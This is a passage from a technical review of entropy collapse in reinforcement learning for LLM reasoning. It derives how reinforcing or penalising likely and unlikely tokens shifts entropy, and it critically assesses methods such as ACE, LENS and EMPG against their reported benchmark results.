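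Researchers disagree about how well the covariance predicts entropy changes in real training. Cui and colleagues reported an exact match, but *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found only weak correlations between the covariance and step-to-step changes in entropy. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.08 and objected that the estimate assumes the same entropy for every prompt in a batch. But *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared 44 pairs of successive checkpoints from 11 training runs and found that the covariance predicted the direction of the change in 42 of them, with a median error of 12.7 percent in the size of the change.

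The disagreement may come partly from what each team put into the formula. The formula is a Taylor expansion when it uses the actual logit changes, so it should hold for any small update. Replacing those changes with advantages requires assuming that the optimiser follows the plain gradient, and *Revisiting Entropy* suggests that the prediction may fail because of this assumption. Comparing checkpoints also averages out noise that dominates a single step.

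### One update at one position

Luo and colleagues work out what happens to entropy when the model samples one token and training reinforces or punishes it. They start with the effect of raising a single logit:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_v} = \pi_v\,(-\ln \pi_v - H)$$

The bracketed term is the token's surprisal minus the average surprisal. Raising a token's logit increases entropy if the token is more surprising than average and decreases it otherwise.

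As the background section showed, sampling token *a* with advantage *A* moves each logit in proportion to *A*(**1**[*v* = *a*] − π_v). Multiplying the two expressions and adding them up over the vocabulary gives the rate at which entropy changes with the step size η:

$$\frac{dH}{d\eta} = -A\,\Phi(p), \qquad \Phi(p) = p\,(\ln p + H) - S, \qquad S = \sum_v \pi_v^2\,(\ln \pi_v + H)$$

where *p* is the probability of the sampled token. The first term of Φ comes from the sampled token's own logit. The second, *S*, comes from the small opposite push that every logit receives, so it is the same whichever token the model draws. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, derive the same formula.

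Take a position with three possible tokens, whose probabilities are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The entropy is 0.613 nats and *S* is 0.215, which gives:

| Probability of the sampled token | Φ | Rate of entropy change if reinforced (*A* = +1) | Rate if punished (*A* = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.097 | −0.097 | +0.097 |
| 0.15 | −0.407 | +0.407 | −0.407 |
| 0.05 | −0.334 | +0.334 | −0.334 |

With a step size of 0.1, reinforcing the likely token lowers the entropy from 0.613 to 0.603, and reinforcing the second token raises it to 0.653. Punishment has the opposite effects. (In the paper's main text, a misprint gives the case of a reinforced unlikely token a negative advantage. The proof in its appendix has the right sign.)

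Luo and colleagues prove that, for any distribution that isn't uniform, Φ changes sign at exactly one probability, which is always greater than *e*^(−*H*). In the example, this probability is about 0.73, while *e*^(−*H*) is 0.54. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) derives a threshold of exactly *e*^(−*H*) for the simpler case where only one logit changes.

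The most likely token is always above Luo and colleagues' threshold, so penalizing it always raises entropy. *e3* (2025) similarly proves that if the model's most likely token is wrong, a small enough penalty on it increases the entropy at that position. If training only reinforced correct tokens, nothing would change there until the model sampled the correct one.

### Why the fall usually wins

Luo and colleagues attribute entropy collapse to likely tokens coming up more often, so that in right answers the updates that lower entropy outnumber those that raise it. But they also prove that Φ averages exactly zero over tokens sampled from the model. In the example, the likely token contributes 0.8 × 0.097 = 0.078, and the two unlikely ones together contribute −0.078. These cancel because unlikely tokens come up less often but have a larger effect each time.

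Frequency therefore can't produce the fall by itself, and the advantage must also depend on which token the model draws. Suppose answers succeed 60 percent of the time after the likely token and 40 percent after either of the others, with an advantage of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Entropy then falls at an average rate of 0.031. If the unlikely tokens were better by the same margin, entropy would rise at that rate. This is the covariance account applied to a single position. When the model's first choice is usually its best one, some of the fall is a normal result of learning.

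A fall in entropy leads to further falls, because unlikely tokens come up less often and training has fewer chances to reinforce them. Luo and colleagues describe this as a self-reinforcing loop, with a matching loop of recovery when entropy rises. Their formal version assumes that the batch's average entropy determines the balance between the two kinds of update.

### Testing the four cases

Hao and colleagues tested the four cases by intervening in training. They called a token likely if its probability was above 0.8 and unlikely if it was below 0.2. In each run, they picked one of the four combinations of likely or unlikely token and positive or negative advantage, and changed the updates for a random 10 percent of those tokens:

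| Token | Predicted effect of its update on entropy | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, positive advantage | Lowers | Removed the update |
| Unlikely, positive advantage | Raises | Doubled the weight |
| Likely, negative advantage | Raises | Doubled the weight |
| Unlikely, negative advantage | Lowers | Removed the update |

All four interventions left entropy higher than under plain GRPO, as predicted. The team then varied the share of tokens affected from 5 to 20 percent and also ran the opposite interventions, which should lower entropy. The effects went in the predicted direction and grew with the share. Doubling the weight of 20 percent of the unlikely tokens with positive advantages raised entropy so much that the team left that run out of its comparison.

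Changing the clipping limits provides another test. The upper limit mostly stops training from reinforcing unlikely tokens, and Hao and colleagues confirmed that most clipping in the first ten steps affected low-probability tokens. Loosening this limit allows more updates that raise entropy, and entropy fell less or even recovered. Loosening the lower limit lets training punish unlikely tokens further. Entropy rose throughout training when a token's probability could fall by at most 10 percent before clipping, but dropped quickly towards zero when the limit was 20 percent or more.

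In these experiments, entropy changed in the predicted direction on average, but the size of each change was harder to predict. Hao and colleagues' formula ignores changes in the logits of tokens that the model didn't draw. Across three models, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.72 with the measured changes. The linear correlation was only 0.39 to 0.42, so a straight-line fit would account for less than a fifth of the variation.

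Much of the rest probably comes from shared parameters, which the formula leaves out. A penalty on "therefore" in one wrong answer can change the probability of "therefore" in thousands of other contexts.

The theorem cannot explain one further result. Hao and colleagues trained one model only on right answers and another only on wrong ones. Entropy collapsed rapidly in the first and stayed high in the second. If the advantages are of equal size, the two kinds of training should, to first order, have the same average effect at any position. Since Φ averages zero, reinforcing successes and punishing failures both favour the tokens that succeed more often.

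The difference may come from steps too large for a first-order formula. In the three-token example, suppose every draw gets the same advantage and the step size is 1. The exact average change in entropy is then about −0.018 if training reinforces every draw and +0.013 if it punishes every draw, while the first-order formula predicts zero for both. Hao and colleagues made 16 updates from each batch of rollouts, which may have had a similar effect. If so, the balance between right and wrong answers can affect entropy even where the theorem predicts no difference.

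### Surprisal and entropy sort tokens differently

The four cases resemble the four classes in Li and colleagues' rule for whole answers:

| Update | Effect on entropy | Similarly named class of answers | Li and colleagues' weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce a likely token | Falls | Confident correct | 0.5 |
| Reinforce an unlikely token | Rises | Uncertain correct | 1.5 |
| Punish a likely token | Rises | Confident error | 1.5 |
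| Punish an unlikely token | Falls | Uncertain error | 1.0 |

If the classes matched, the rule would strengthen both kinds of update that raise entropy, weaken one of the two kinds that lower it, and leave the other unchanged. This is the best theoretical argument for giving more weight to confident errors and uncertain correct answers.

However, the theorem sorts tokens by surprisal, while the weighting rules sort them by entropy. At an uncertain position like the one in the example, the model still samples the likely token four times out of five, and reinforcing that token lowers entropy. An uncertain correct answer consists mostly of such likely tokens, so giving the whole answer more weight strengthens many updates that lower entropy along with the few that raise it.

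We can measure the difference in the example with success rates of 60 and 40 percent. Suppose an algorithm multiplies each token's advantage by one of Li and colleagues' four weights, and chooses the weight in different ways:

| How the algorithm chooses the weight | Average rate of entropy change |
|---|---|
| No weights | −0.031 |
| By entropy, with the position classed as confident | −0.031 |
| By entropy, with the position classed as uncertain | −0.039 |
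| By the surprisal of the drawn token (likely = confident, unlikely = uncertain) | +0.023 |

Sorting by surprisal turns the fall into a rise. Sorting by entropy either makes no difference or makes entropy fall a quarter faster.

This follows because Φ averages to zero. A weight based on the position's entropy is the same for all tokens the model might draw there. The weight may differ between right and wrong answers, but it only multiplies the average change by a positive number. At least to first order, it can speed up or slow down the change at a position but not reverse it.

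Experiments support this. When Hao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with Cheng and colleagues' entropy term and with GTPO, entropy collapsed faster than under plain GRPO once it had begun to fall. They explain that entropy changes most at uncertain positions, so stronger updates there amplify any change already under way. They describe the first version of GTPO, which lacks the extra penalty for confident errors.

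Punishing a confident error also raises entropy less than the table of cases suggests, and the effect shrinks as the model's confidence in the error grows. At the peaked position from the background section, with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, Φ is only 0.005 for the likely token. Punishing that token raises entropy at a rate of 0.005, and a weight of 1.5 increases the rate to 0.008. Reinforcing one of the rare tokens would raise entropy at a rate of 0.172.

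The two ways of sorting overlap somewhat. Zhang and colleagues found that updates that raised entropy tended to occur at positions with higher entropy. The tokens that raised it most included connecting words such as "and", "that" and "first", while "find", "product" and "final" were typical of those that lowered it. Selecting uncertain positions therefore picks up more of the useful tokens, but it also picks up the likely tokens drawn at the same positions.

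Errors on unlikely tokens may deserve more attention than the four-way rule gives them. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* measured how the covariance that lowers entropy was spread over tokens. The top 1 percent of tokens accounted for 5 to 18 percent of it in successful answers and 70 to 99 percent in failed ones, although for one training method, ties expanded the failed-answer group to more than half of the tokens. If the top tokens in failed answers are mostly punished rare tokens, as the theorem would suggest, giving less weight to a small number of them could preserve a good deal of entropy.

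### Whole answers can change where the model goes

Weights on whole answers can also raise entropy by changing which contexts the policy visits. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) splits the change in a policy's average entropy into two parts. The first comes from changes in the distributions at contexts the old policy visited, and the second comes from the new policy visiting different contexts. The theorem covers only the first part.

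Suppose a model uses one method for half its answers and another for the rest. The first produces predictable text, with an average entropy of 0.1 nats per token, and the second produces less predictable text, with an average of 0.3. If the answers are equally long, the model's average entropy is 0.2. If training makes it choose the second method 80 percent of the time, the average rises to 0.26, even though the model has become more certain about which method to use.

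Li and colleagues' rule can cause this kind of shift. It amounts to a bonus for uncertain answers, so training favours early choices that lead to uncertain text, which may be why their judge's entropy rose. Token-level weights don't reward early choices for later uncertainty, so the whole-answer rule is more likely to raise average entropy. The increase needn't mean that the model is trying more ways to solve the problem.

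### How small a change can reverse the trend?

Luo and colleagues claim that training under GRPO is close to a tipping point. Let Λ be the sum of *A*Φ over all tokens in a batch, so that entropy falls when Λ is positive. Let Γ be the sum of *A*|Φ| over unlikely tokens in right answers, the ones whose reinforcement raises entropy. Multiplying the advantages of those tokens by *W* changes the batch's average entropy at the rate

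$$\frac{d\bar H}{d\eta} = -\frac{1}{N}\Big[\Lambda - (W-1)\,\Gamma\Big]$$

where *N* is the number of tokens. The direction reverses when *W* exceeds the critical weight

$$W^* = 1 + \frac{\Lambda}{\Gamma}$$

The terms of Λ largely cancel because Φ averages zero at every position, while the terms of Γ add up because they all have the same sign. Luo and colleagues prove that, for long answers and large batches, *W*\* exceeds 1 by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*, where *T* is the length of an answer. Once *W* is above *W*\*, increasing it further only makes entropy rise faster.

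The proof rests on four assumptions:

- No single choice of token changes the expected advantage by more than a constant divided by *T*.
- The average size of the advantages doesn't shrink towards zero.
- A fixed share of all tokens are in right answers and have a surprisal at least as high as the entropy at their position, and their combined effect on entropy doesn't vanish.
- The total size of all the effects grows no faster than the number of tokens.

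The first assumption is the most doubtful, because it has to hold for every token at every position, and some choices determine whether an answer succeeds. In Zhao and colleagues' measurements, described in the previous section, a tenth of the tokens in right answers held half of the total forking value. The third assumption weakens as entropy collapses, because surprising tokens become rare. In Luo and colleagues' feedback argument, *W*\* rises as entropy falls, so a small weight should work best before entropy has fallen far.

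The three-token example shows how much the first assumption matters. *W*\* is 1.008 if success rates are 50.1 percent after the likely token and 49.9 percent after the others, but 2 if the rates are 60 and 40 percent.

The experiments support the claim better than the proof does. Luo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with extra weight on the most surprising tenth of tokens in right answers. A weight of only 1.01 already slowed the decline in entropy. Weights of 1.05 or more made entropy grow steadily, and weights of 2 or more made training diverge. The selection was only approximate, since about 60 percent of the chosen tokens were on the side of the threshold that raises entropy early in training, rising to about 95 percent later. (Their full method, STARE, switches the extra weight off once entropy reaches a target.)

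These results suggest that a small weight can work because most token choices hardly affect the outcome. When the choice is between "so" and "thus", even a slight extra weight on the less likely word is enough to raise entropy. But the same weight can't stop the model from settling on one option when that option is much more successful than the others. Average entropy may therefore stay level, or even rise, while the model loses its alternatives at the few positions that decide the answer.

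## Does punishing confident errors harder improve the model?

The four-way rule's treatment of errors assumes that penalizing wrong answers teaches a model something useful, and that confident errors should be penalized more heavily than other errors. Experiments support the first assumption well, at least for some models. The evidence for the second is weaker, because methods that penalize confident errors more heavily also tend to penalize all errors more heavily.

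### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems from a collection called MATH, with eight rollouts per prompt. One version of the program updated the model only on right answers, with a reward of +1, and another only on wrong answers, with a reward of −1. A third used both but cut the reward for right answers to 0.1. The scores in percent were:

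| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Wrong answers, plus right ones at a tenth | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training on wrong answers alone raised Pass@1 almost as much as GRPO did, although the model never got a reward for a right answer. It also preserved the original Pass@256 on MATH, where GRPO lost 1.4 points and training on right answers lost 5.7. As in Hao and colleagues' similar experiment, entropy dropped quickly with right answers only and stayed high with wrong answers only. (The comparison with GRPO isn't perfectly clean, because the GRPO runs also included a small penalty for moving away from the original model.)

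A model can learn from errors alone because lowering the total probability of wrong answers raises the total probability of right ones. With unlimited samples and tiny update steps, training only on errors would produce the same model as training only on correct answers.

In practice, each update relies on a few samples, and training on right answers has different weaknesses from training on wrong ones. When the model already solves a problem, only training on right answers changes it, and this reinforces the sampled solutions, which narrows the range of solutions the model produces. When the model can't solve a problem, the update comes entirely from wrong answers and makes everything the model tried less likely. The lost probability goes mainly to the model's other likely choices, which helps if one of them leads to a solution.

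If none does, the penalties may just scatter probability, which could explain some failures in later work. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained three models for 300 steps each. Training only on wrong answers matched DAPO's Pass@32 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and ended up writing garbled text, and a third model, which had learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, got worse. Zhu and colleagues also saw performance decline after hundreds of updates, but not when they kept a tenth of the reward for right answers.

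Models therefore seem to need both kinds of feedback, and the balance between them matters. Tang and colleagues multiplied the advantages of either right or wrong answers by factors from 0.2 to 5 and found that training depended mainly on the ratio between the two weights. Their best validation results came when errors counted twice as much as successes.

None of these schemes uses the model's confidence. Penalizing confident errors more heavily therefore has to work better than penalizing all errors more heavily, not just better than plain GRPO.

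### ACE: confidence compared with the starting model

Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, propose a method called Asymmetric Confidence-aware Error Penalty (ACE). The team works at LinkedIn and is not the one behind the entropy-flow paper discussed earlier. ACE leaves the advantages of right answers unchanged. It increases the penalty on a wrong answer according to how much more probable that answer has become since training began:

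$$c = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad A' = A\,\big(1+\alpha\,\operatorname{softplus}(c)\big), \qquad \operatorname{softplus}(c)=\ln(1+e^{c})$$

Here π_ref is the reference model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, and α is 1 by default. Softplus is nearly zero when *c* is very negative and nearly equal to *c* when *c* is large. Xu, Sang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error:

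| Kind of error | Example of *c* | Probability compared with the start | Factor on the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 2 | 7.4 times as high | 3.13 |
| Exploratory | 0 | Unchanged | 1.69 |
| Self-correcting | −3 | One twentieth | 1.05 |

The ACE paper describes overconfident errors as ones that reinforcement learning itself has strengthened. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with plain GRPO, a substantial share of its wrong answers became much more probable than they had been at the start. According to the paper, ACE largely leaves alone exploratory errors, which are ordinary variation, and self-correcting errors, which the model is already abandoning. However, the formula raises the penalty on an exploratory error by 69 percent.

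An error can count as confident by entropy but not by the log-ratio *c*, or the reverse. If the original model made a mistake with near certainty and the trained model still does, its entropy is low, so the four-way rule would give the error a weight of 1.5. But the log-ratio is zero, so ACE treats the error as exploratory. ACE also treats a hesitant wrong answer as overconfident if that answer was much less probable before training. ACE therefore targets errors that training has reinforced, whereas the "systematic misconceptions" Li and colleagues had in mind may well predate reinforcement learning.

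ACE also can't correct an error that the model makes in every rollout, because it only multiplies GRPO's advantages, which are then all zero.

### What the regularisation theorem says

A regulariser is a quantity that training keeps small in addition to pursuing its main goal. Xu, Sang and colleagues relate ACE to this one:

$$R_{\text{sel}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,|A(x)|\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\operatorname{softplus}\big(c(y)\big)\Big]$$

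where |*A*(*x*)| is the size of GRPO's ordinary penalty for that prompt. Their theorem states that, with unlimited samples from the current policy, the extra update from ACE is the update that would reduce *R*_sel, minus a residual. The residual exists because the program treats the softplus factor as a constant, as entropy weighting does, although *c* depends on the model's parameters too. By the formula, ACE applies 71 percent of the regulariser's full push to an error with a log-ratio of 2, and 58 percent to one with a log-ratio of 0. The authors defend leaving out the rest, since otherwise the size of the penalty would itself become a target of optimisation, which might make training oscillate.

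For strongly overconfident errors, softplus(*c*) is close to *c*, so *R*_sel resembles a KL divergence, the average log-ratio between two models. Many GRPO programs penalise the KL divergence over all answers, which also limits growth in confidence on correct answers. ACE would apply that penalty only to overconfident errors.

But this describes ACE well only if log-ratios differ widely between errors. When they are all near zero, softplus is about 0.69 for every error, so *R*_sel is about 0.69|*A*(*x*)| times the probability of answering wrongly. The ordinary penalty already reduces that probability.

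According to a second theorem, ACE improves the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, but the theorem's stated conditions don't guarantee this. The last step of the proof also assumes that the softplus factor rises linearly with how closely an error's gradient aligns with the average error gradient, and that this alignment follows a bell curve. If the factor instead rises with the square of the alignment, the stated conditions can still hold, but the same calculation gives a worse ratio.

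### ACE's results on three models

The team trained three models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per prompt. For each model, it kept the settings the same with and without ACE. It repeated each training run five times for the MATH 500 results, so these are among the better-documented gains in this literature. Pass@32 in percent, with 95 percent confidence intervals, was:

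| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with ACE | DAPO | DAPO with ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 93.5 | 91.3 ± 0.5 | 94.3 ± 0.4 | 94.6 ± 0.6 | 96.1 ± 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 90.6 | 88.6 ± 0.7 | 91.1 ± 0.5 | 90.4 ± 0.8 | 91.6 ± 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.8 | 79.3 ± 0.8 | 81.5 ± 0.9 | 80.4 ± 0.9 | 82.1 ± 0.9 |

Adding ACE to GRPO raised Pass@32 by 2.2 to 3.0 points, clearly more than the variation between runs. Adding it to DAPO gave a smaller gain of 1.2 to 1.7 points. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO without ACE did about as well as GRPO with it. Xu, Sang and colleagues think ACE and DAPO partly address the same problem.

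ACE made little difference to accuracy on a single attempt. Pass@1 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 73.4 to 74.2 percent, which is within the error bars of 0.8 and 0.7. It also rose on the other two models, but again within the margin of error.

The ACE paper describes the method as expanding the range of problems a model can solve. For the two Qwen models trained with GRPO, Pass@32 was slightly higher than the original model's, by 0.8 and 0.5 points. Llama's Pass@32 stayed below its original score with every method. It did better than before training with up to four attempts per problem but worse with eight or more, so ACE recovered only part of the performance Llama had lost through reinforcement learning.

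On AIME 2025, ACE raised the Pass@32 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 33.7 percent with GRPO to 36.4 percent, and from 37.1 percent with DAPO to 38.6 percent. The benchmark has 30 problems, so even the larger gain is less than one problem.

During training, the team also sampled 32 answers per held-out prompt from the two Qwen models every 25 steps and measured the share of wrong answers with a positive log-ratio. Both this share and the average log-ratio of those answers were lower with ACE than with GRPO at every checkpoint, although the values do not appear in the text. The penalty therefore reduced confident errors, as intended, but a heavier penalty on all errors might have done so too.

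Entropy also fell more slowly with ACE, but the team reports it only for the first 20 steps, when ACE is closest to a uniform increase in penalties. At the first step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every error has a log-ratio of zero and its penalty is multiplied by 1.69. Zhu and colleagues and Tang and colleagues also saw entropy fall more slowly when errors counted for more, so the ACE curves provide little evidence about the benefit of singling out overconfident errors.

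### Is the penalty selective or just larger?

ACE may remain close to a uniform increase throughout training. The examples of 3.13, 1.69 and 1.05 use the log-ratio of a whole answer, but in the experiments, the program divides this log-ratio by the number of tokens so that long and short answers are comparable. To reach a factor of 3.13, the *average* token in an answer must therefore have become 7.4 times as likely. (This objection is an inference from the formula. The paper's appendices give no typical log-ratios that would confirm or refute it.)

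An average log-ratio of 2 is close to impossible. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the average log-ratio can't exceed the answer's average surprisal per token under the reference model. The mathematics model in the entropy-flow paper began with an average entropy of about 0.25 nats. If a wrong answer is as predictable as that model's own answers, its log-ratio is at most about 0.25, and ACE's factor is at most 1.83. A log-ratio of 2 would require an average surprisal of at least 2 nats, which is eight times as high.

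Typical values are probably lower still, because reinforcement learning leaves most tokens nearly unchanged. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compared the next-token distributions of a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training. The difference was near zero at more than 98 percent of positions after training with GRPO and more than 83 percent after training with DAPO. Suppose 2 percent of an answer's tokens become 2.7 times as likely and the rest stay the same. The average log-ratio is then 0.02 and the factor is 1.70. If 17 percent of the tokens change that much, the factor rises only to 1.78.

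These estimates may be too low for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose run had the largest gain. Xu, Sang and colleagues trained it with a learning rate 20 times the one they used for Qwen3-8B-Base, so it may have moved further from its starting point.

Multiplying every penalty by 1.69 would still change what the model learns from, mostly by adding weight to problems that it nearly always solves. As with Cheng and colleagues' entropy term, the average effect depends on the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers. If a share *p* of a group's answers is right, the heavier penalties widen this gap by a factor of 1 + 0.69*p*. Learning then speeds up by 60 percent when seven of eight answers are right, but by only 9 percent when one of eight is.

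The team's tests of α are compatible with a uniform effect. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results were:

| α | Factor if the log-ratio is zero | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 1.00 | 73.4 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 73.5 | 91.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 73.8 | 93.2 |
| 1 | 1.69 | 74.2 | 94.3 |
| 2 | 2.39 | 73.5 | 93.5 |
| 5 | 4.47 | 72.4 | 92.0 |

A factor of about 1.69 gave the best results, and the next higher setting, 2.39, did somewhat worse. Tang and colleagues' best setting falls between the two, doubling the relative weight of all errors.

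One experiment counts against the objection. Xu, Sang and colleagues replaced softplus with ReLU, which equals *c* when *c* is positive and zero otherwise. This variant gives no extra penalty to exploratory or self-correcting errors, so it has no uniform part. It reached a Pass@32 of 93.1 percent, 1.8 points above GRPO and 1.2 below the softplus version.

If average log-ratios rarely exceed 0.25, the ReLU variant rarely raises penalties by more than a quarter, and usually by much less. Yet it did about as well as α = 0.5, which raises all penalties by at least a third if log-ratios are near zero. Either choosing the right errors to penalize more helps, or log-ratios are larger than the estimates above. Both explanations would weaken the objection, though the paper gives no margin of error for the ReLU result.

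The remaining 1.2 points may well come from the uniform part, since softplus exceeds ReLU by the most at a log-ratio of zero. The authors instead credit the smoothness of softplus, because ReLU's kink at zero could destabilise the gradient. But no gradient flows through the factor in either version, so the kink shouldn't matter.

Two controls would settle whether punishing confident errors harder improves the model. One would multiply every error's penalty by ACE's average factor in that batch. The other would shuffle ACE's factors among the wrong answers, which keeps their spread but removes their link to confidence. If ACE beat both over several runs, the benefit would have to come from identifying overconfident errors.

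### Two other measures of confidence

Tang and colleagues come close to such a comparison with A3PO, a method that weights individual tokens. It initially doubles the advantages of the most probable fifth of tokens in wrong answers and the least probable fifth in right ones, then returns to equal weights over 200 steps. On Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO averaged 48.3 percent over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH 500. With extra weight only on the probable tokens in wrong answers, the average was 50.8 percent. Zhu and colleagues' uniform scheme, which cuts the reward for right answers to a tenth, averaged 49.5 percent on the same tests.

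Selecting confident tokens appeared to work better than a uniform change, but the comparison was uneven. Tang and colleagues had tuned their own method, while the uniform scheme used a ratio far from the one they had found best. They also reported each run's best checkpoint as measured on the test problems, which inflates scores.

The size of the gain is also puzzling. The most probable fifth of tokens must have probabilities extremely close to 1, so even doubling the penalty hardly changes them. He et al. found that most of the benefit of negative feedback comes from uncertain tokens, which also makes the most probable tokens an unlikely source of a large improvement.

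Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, measure confidence without a reference model. Their method, LENS, uses the geometric mean *p* of an answer's token probabilities, and gives a wrong answer the reward

$$\tilde r = -\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{p}{D-p}$$

where *G* is the group size and *D* is at least twice the highest *p* in the group. Right answers still get 1. The formula comes from treating the policy as a model that predicts which answers are correct. When such a model is fitted by maximum likelihood, it incurs a larger penalty for assigning a high probability to a wrong answer.

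With 16 rollouts, wrong answers get rewards between 0 and −0.0625. In groups that contain right answers, confidence can change an error's reward by at most a sixteenth of the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. The method matters more in groups where every answer is wrong, which made up nearly 45 percent of groups early in one model's training. In those groups, LENS subtracts the mean reward and pushes down the most confident errors. It also slightly reinforces the least confident ones, as the four-way rule does.

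LENS raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's Pass@1 on MATH from 54.1 to 56.6 percent and its Pass@16 from 72.7 to 75.3 percent, averaged over two runs. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 1.5 points on Pass@1 and 1.8 on Pass@16. Feng and colleagues report strong improvements even when they applied LENS only to groups in which every answer was wrong.

This is cleaner evidence for using confidence than ACE's main result, because subtracting the mean removes any penalty that all the errors in a group share, so the updates depend only on differences in confidence. But the updates are tiny. Feng and colleagues multiply them by a further 0.25, so by the published formula, no advantage in an all-wrong group can exceed 0.015, compared with 1 in an evenly split GRPO group. Small systematic changes can add up, since Luo and colleagues found that a weight of only 1.01 could slow the fall in entropy. Still,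 two runs per model are weak evidence that such small updates have so large an effect.

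## Why do other methods give confident answers more weight?

ACE and LENS change only the rewards of wrong answers. Several other methods also punish confident errors harder, but they reinforce confident right answers more than uncertain ones, the reverse of the four-way rule. The main arguments for this are that uncertain text already produces the largest gradients, so training should limit those updates, not enlarge them, and that a model should be sure when it is right and unsure when it is wrong.

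### EMPG: weighting the steps of an agent

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the argument about gradients in *Harnessing Uncertainty*. Their method, Entropy-Modulated Policy Gradients (EMPG), comes from ByteDance, and ICML accepted the paper in 2026. They designed it for agents, meaning language models that carry out a task over many steps and get feedback only at the end on whether they succeeded. In each step, the model writes out its reasoning and then issues a command.

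The argument for these methods starts from the gradient-size identity explained earlier, by which uncertain positions produce larger updates on average. According to this argument, confident, correct steps therefore get too little reinforcement, while uncertain steps add noise that can destabilise training. A plain-language summary in the ICML listing for *Harnessing Uncertainty* says, "If the agent was uncertain, the training process should be more cautious."

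EMPG averages the token entropies within each step. It then rescales these averages so that the most confident step in the batch has a value *h* of 0 and the most uncertain has a value of 1. If *A* is the advantage of the whole attempt, step *t* gets

$$A'_t = A\,g(h_t) + \zeta\, e^{-h_{t+1}}, \qquad g(h) = \frac{e^{-h}}{\text{batch average of } e^{-h}}$$

and the program finally subtracts the batch mean from all these values. (The general formula has an adjustable constant in each exponent, but both are 1 in the experiments.)

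The factor *g* averages exactly 1 over the batch, so it moves weight between steps without changing the total. For a batch of three steps it works out as follows:

| Rescaled entropy | Factor *g* | If the attempt succeeds (*A* = +1) | If it fails (*A* = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.52 | +1.52 | −1.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | +0.92 | −0.92 |
| 1 | 0.56 | +0.56 | −0.56 |

The gap between success and failure is 3.04 at the most confident step and 1.12 at the most uncertain one, so the factor doesn't cancel on average, whereas GTPO's bonuses often do. HAPO shifts learning in the opposite direction and by much less.

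How well this evens out the gradients depends on the steps in the batch. At the peaked and uniform four-token distributions used earlier, the typical (root-mean-square) gradient lengths are 0.24 and 0.87, a ratio of 3.6. If these were the most confident and most uncertain steps in a batch, EMPG would reduce the ratio to 1.3. But a single outlier can weaken the effect, because the rescaling uses the lowest and highest entropies in the batch. If one step has an entropy of 2 nats and all the others lie between 0.05 and 0.3, the weights of the others differ by at most 14 percent.

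The second term in the formula is a bonus for a clear next step, and it is largest when the model is confident right after the current step. The coefficient ζ is 0.05 or 0.1, so the bonus can separate two steps by at most 0.03 or 0.06. Because the bonus applies whether or not an attempt succeeds, EMPG slightly favours steps that were followed by confident ones even when every attempt at a task fails. The bonus also rewards the model for reaching situations in which its own text is predictable, whereas the four-way rule favours early choices that lead to uncertain text.

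The weak point in the argument is its inference that large gradients are noisy. The identity gives the size of a gradient but not how much of it is useful. He, Wu and colleagues cite the same identity in favour of HAPO, because most of the learning may come from large updates at uncertain tokens. An appendix to the EMPG paper also presents the method as gradient ascent on a combined objective, but it gives no explicit formula for the part that EMPG reweights, so the derivation is more an interpretation of the rule than a guarantee about it.

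### EMPG's results on agent tasks

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The percentages of tasks completed, averaged over three runs, were:

| Model and algorithm | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with EMPG | WebShop | WebShop with EMPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 65.6 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 60.8 |
| 1.5B, DAPO | 80.8 | 88.1 | 73.2 | 73.8 |
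| 7B, GRPO | 74.8 | 78.5 | 65.6 | 69.3 |
| 7B, DAPO | 90.0 | 91.6 | 79.6 | 82.7 |

All eight comparisons favour EMPG on average, but its effect varies widely between task types. With the smaller model and GRPO, EMPG raised success on heating tasks from 35.7 to 76.2 percent, and with the larger one it lowered success on cleaning tasks from 88.1 to 74.8 percent. With three runs, the results evidently still depend a good deal on chance.

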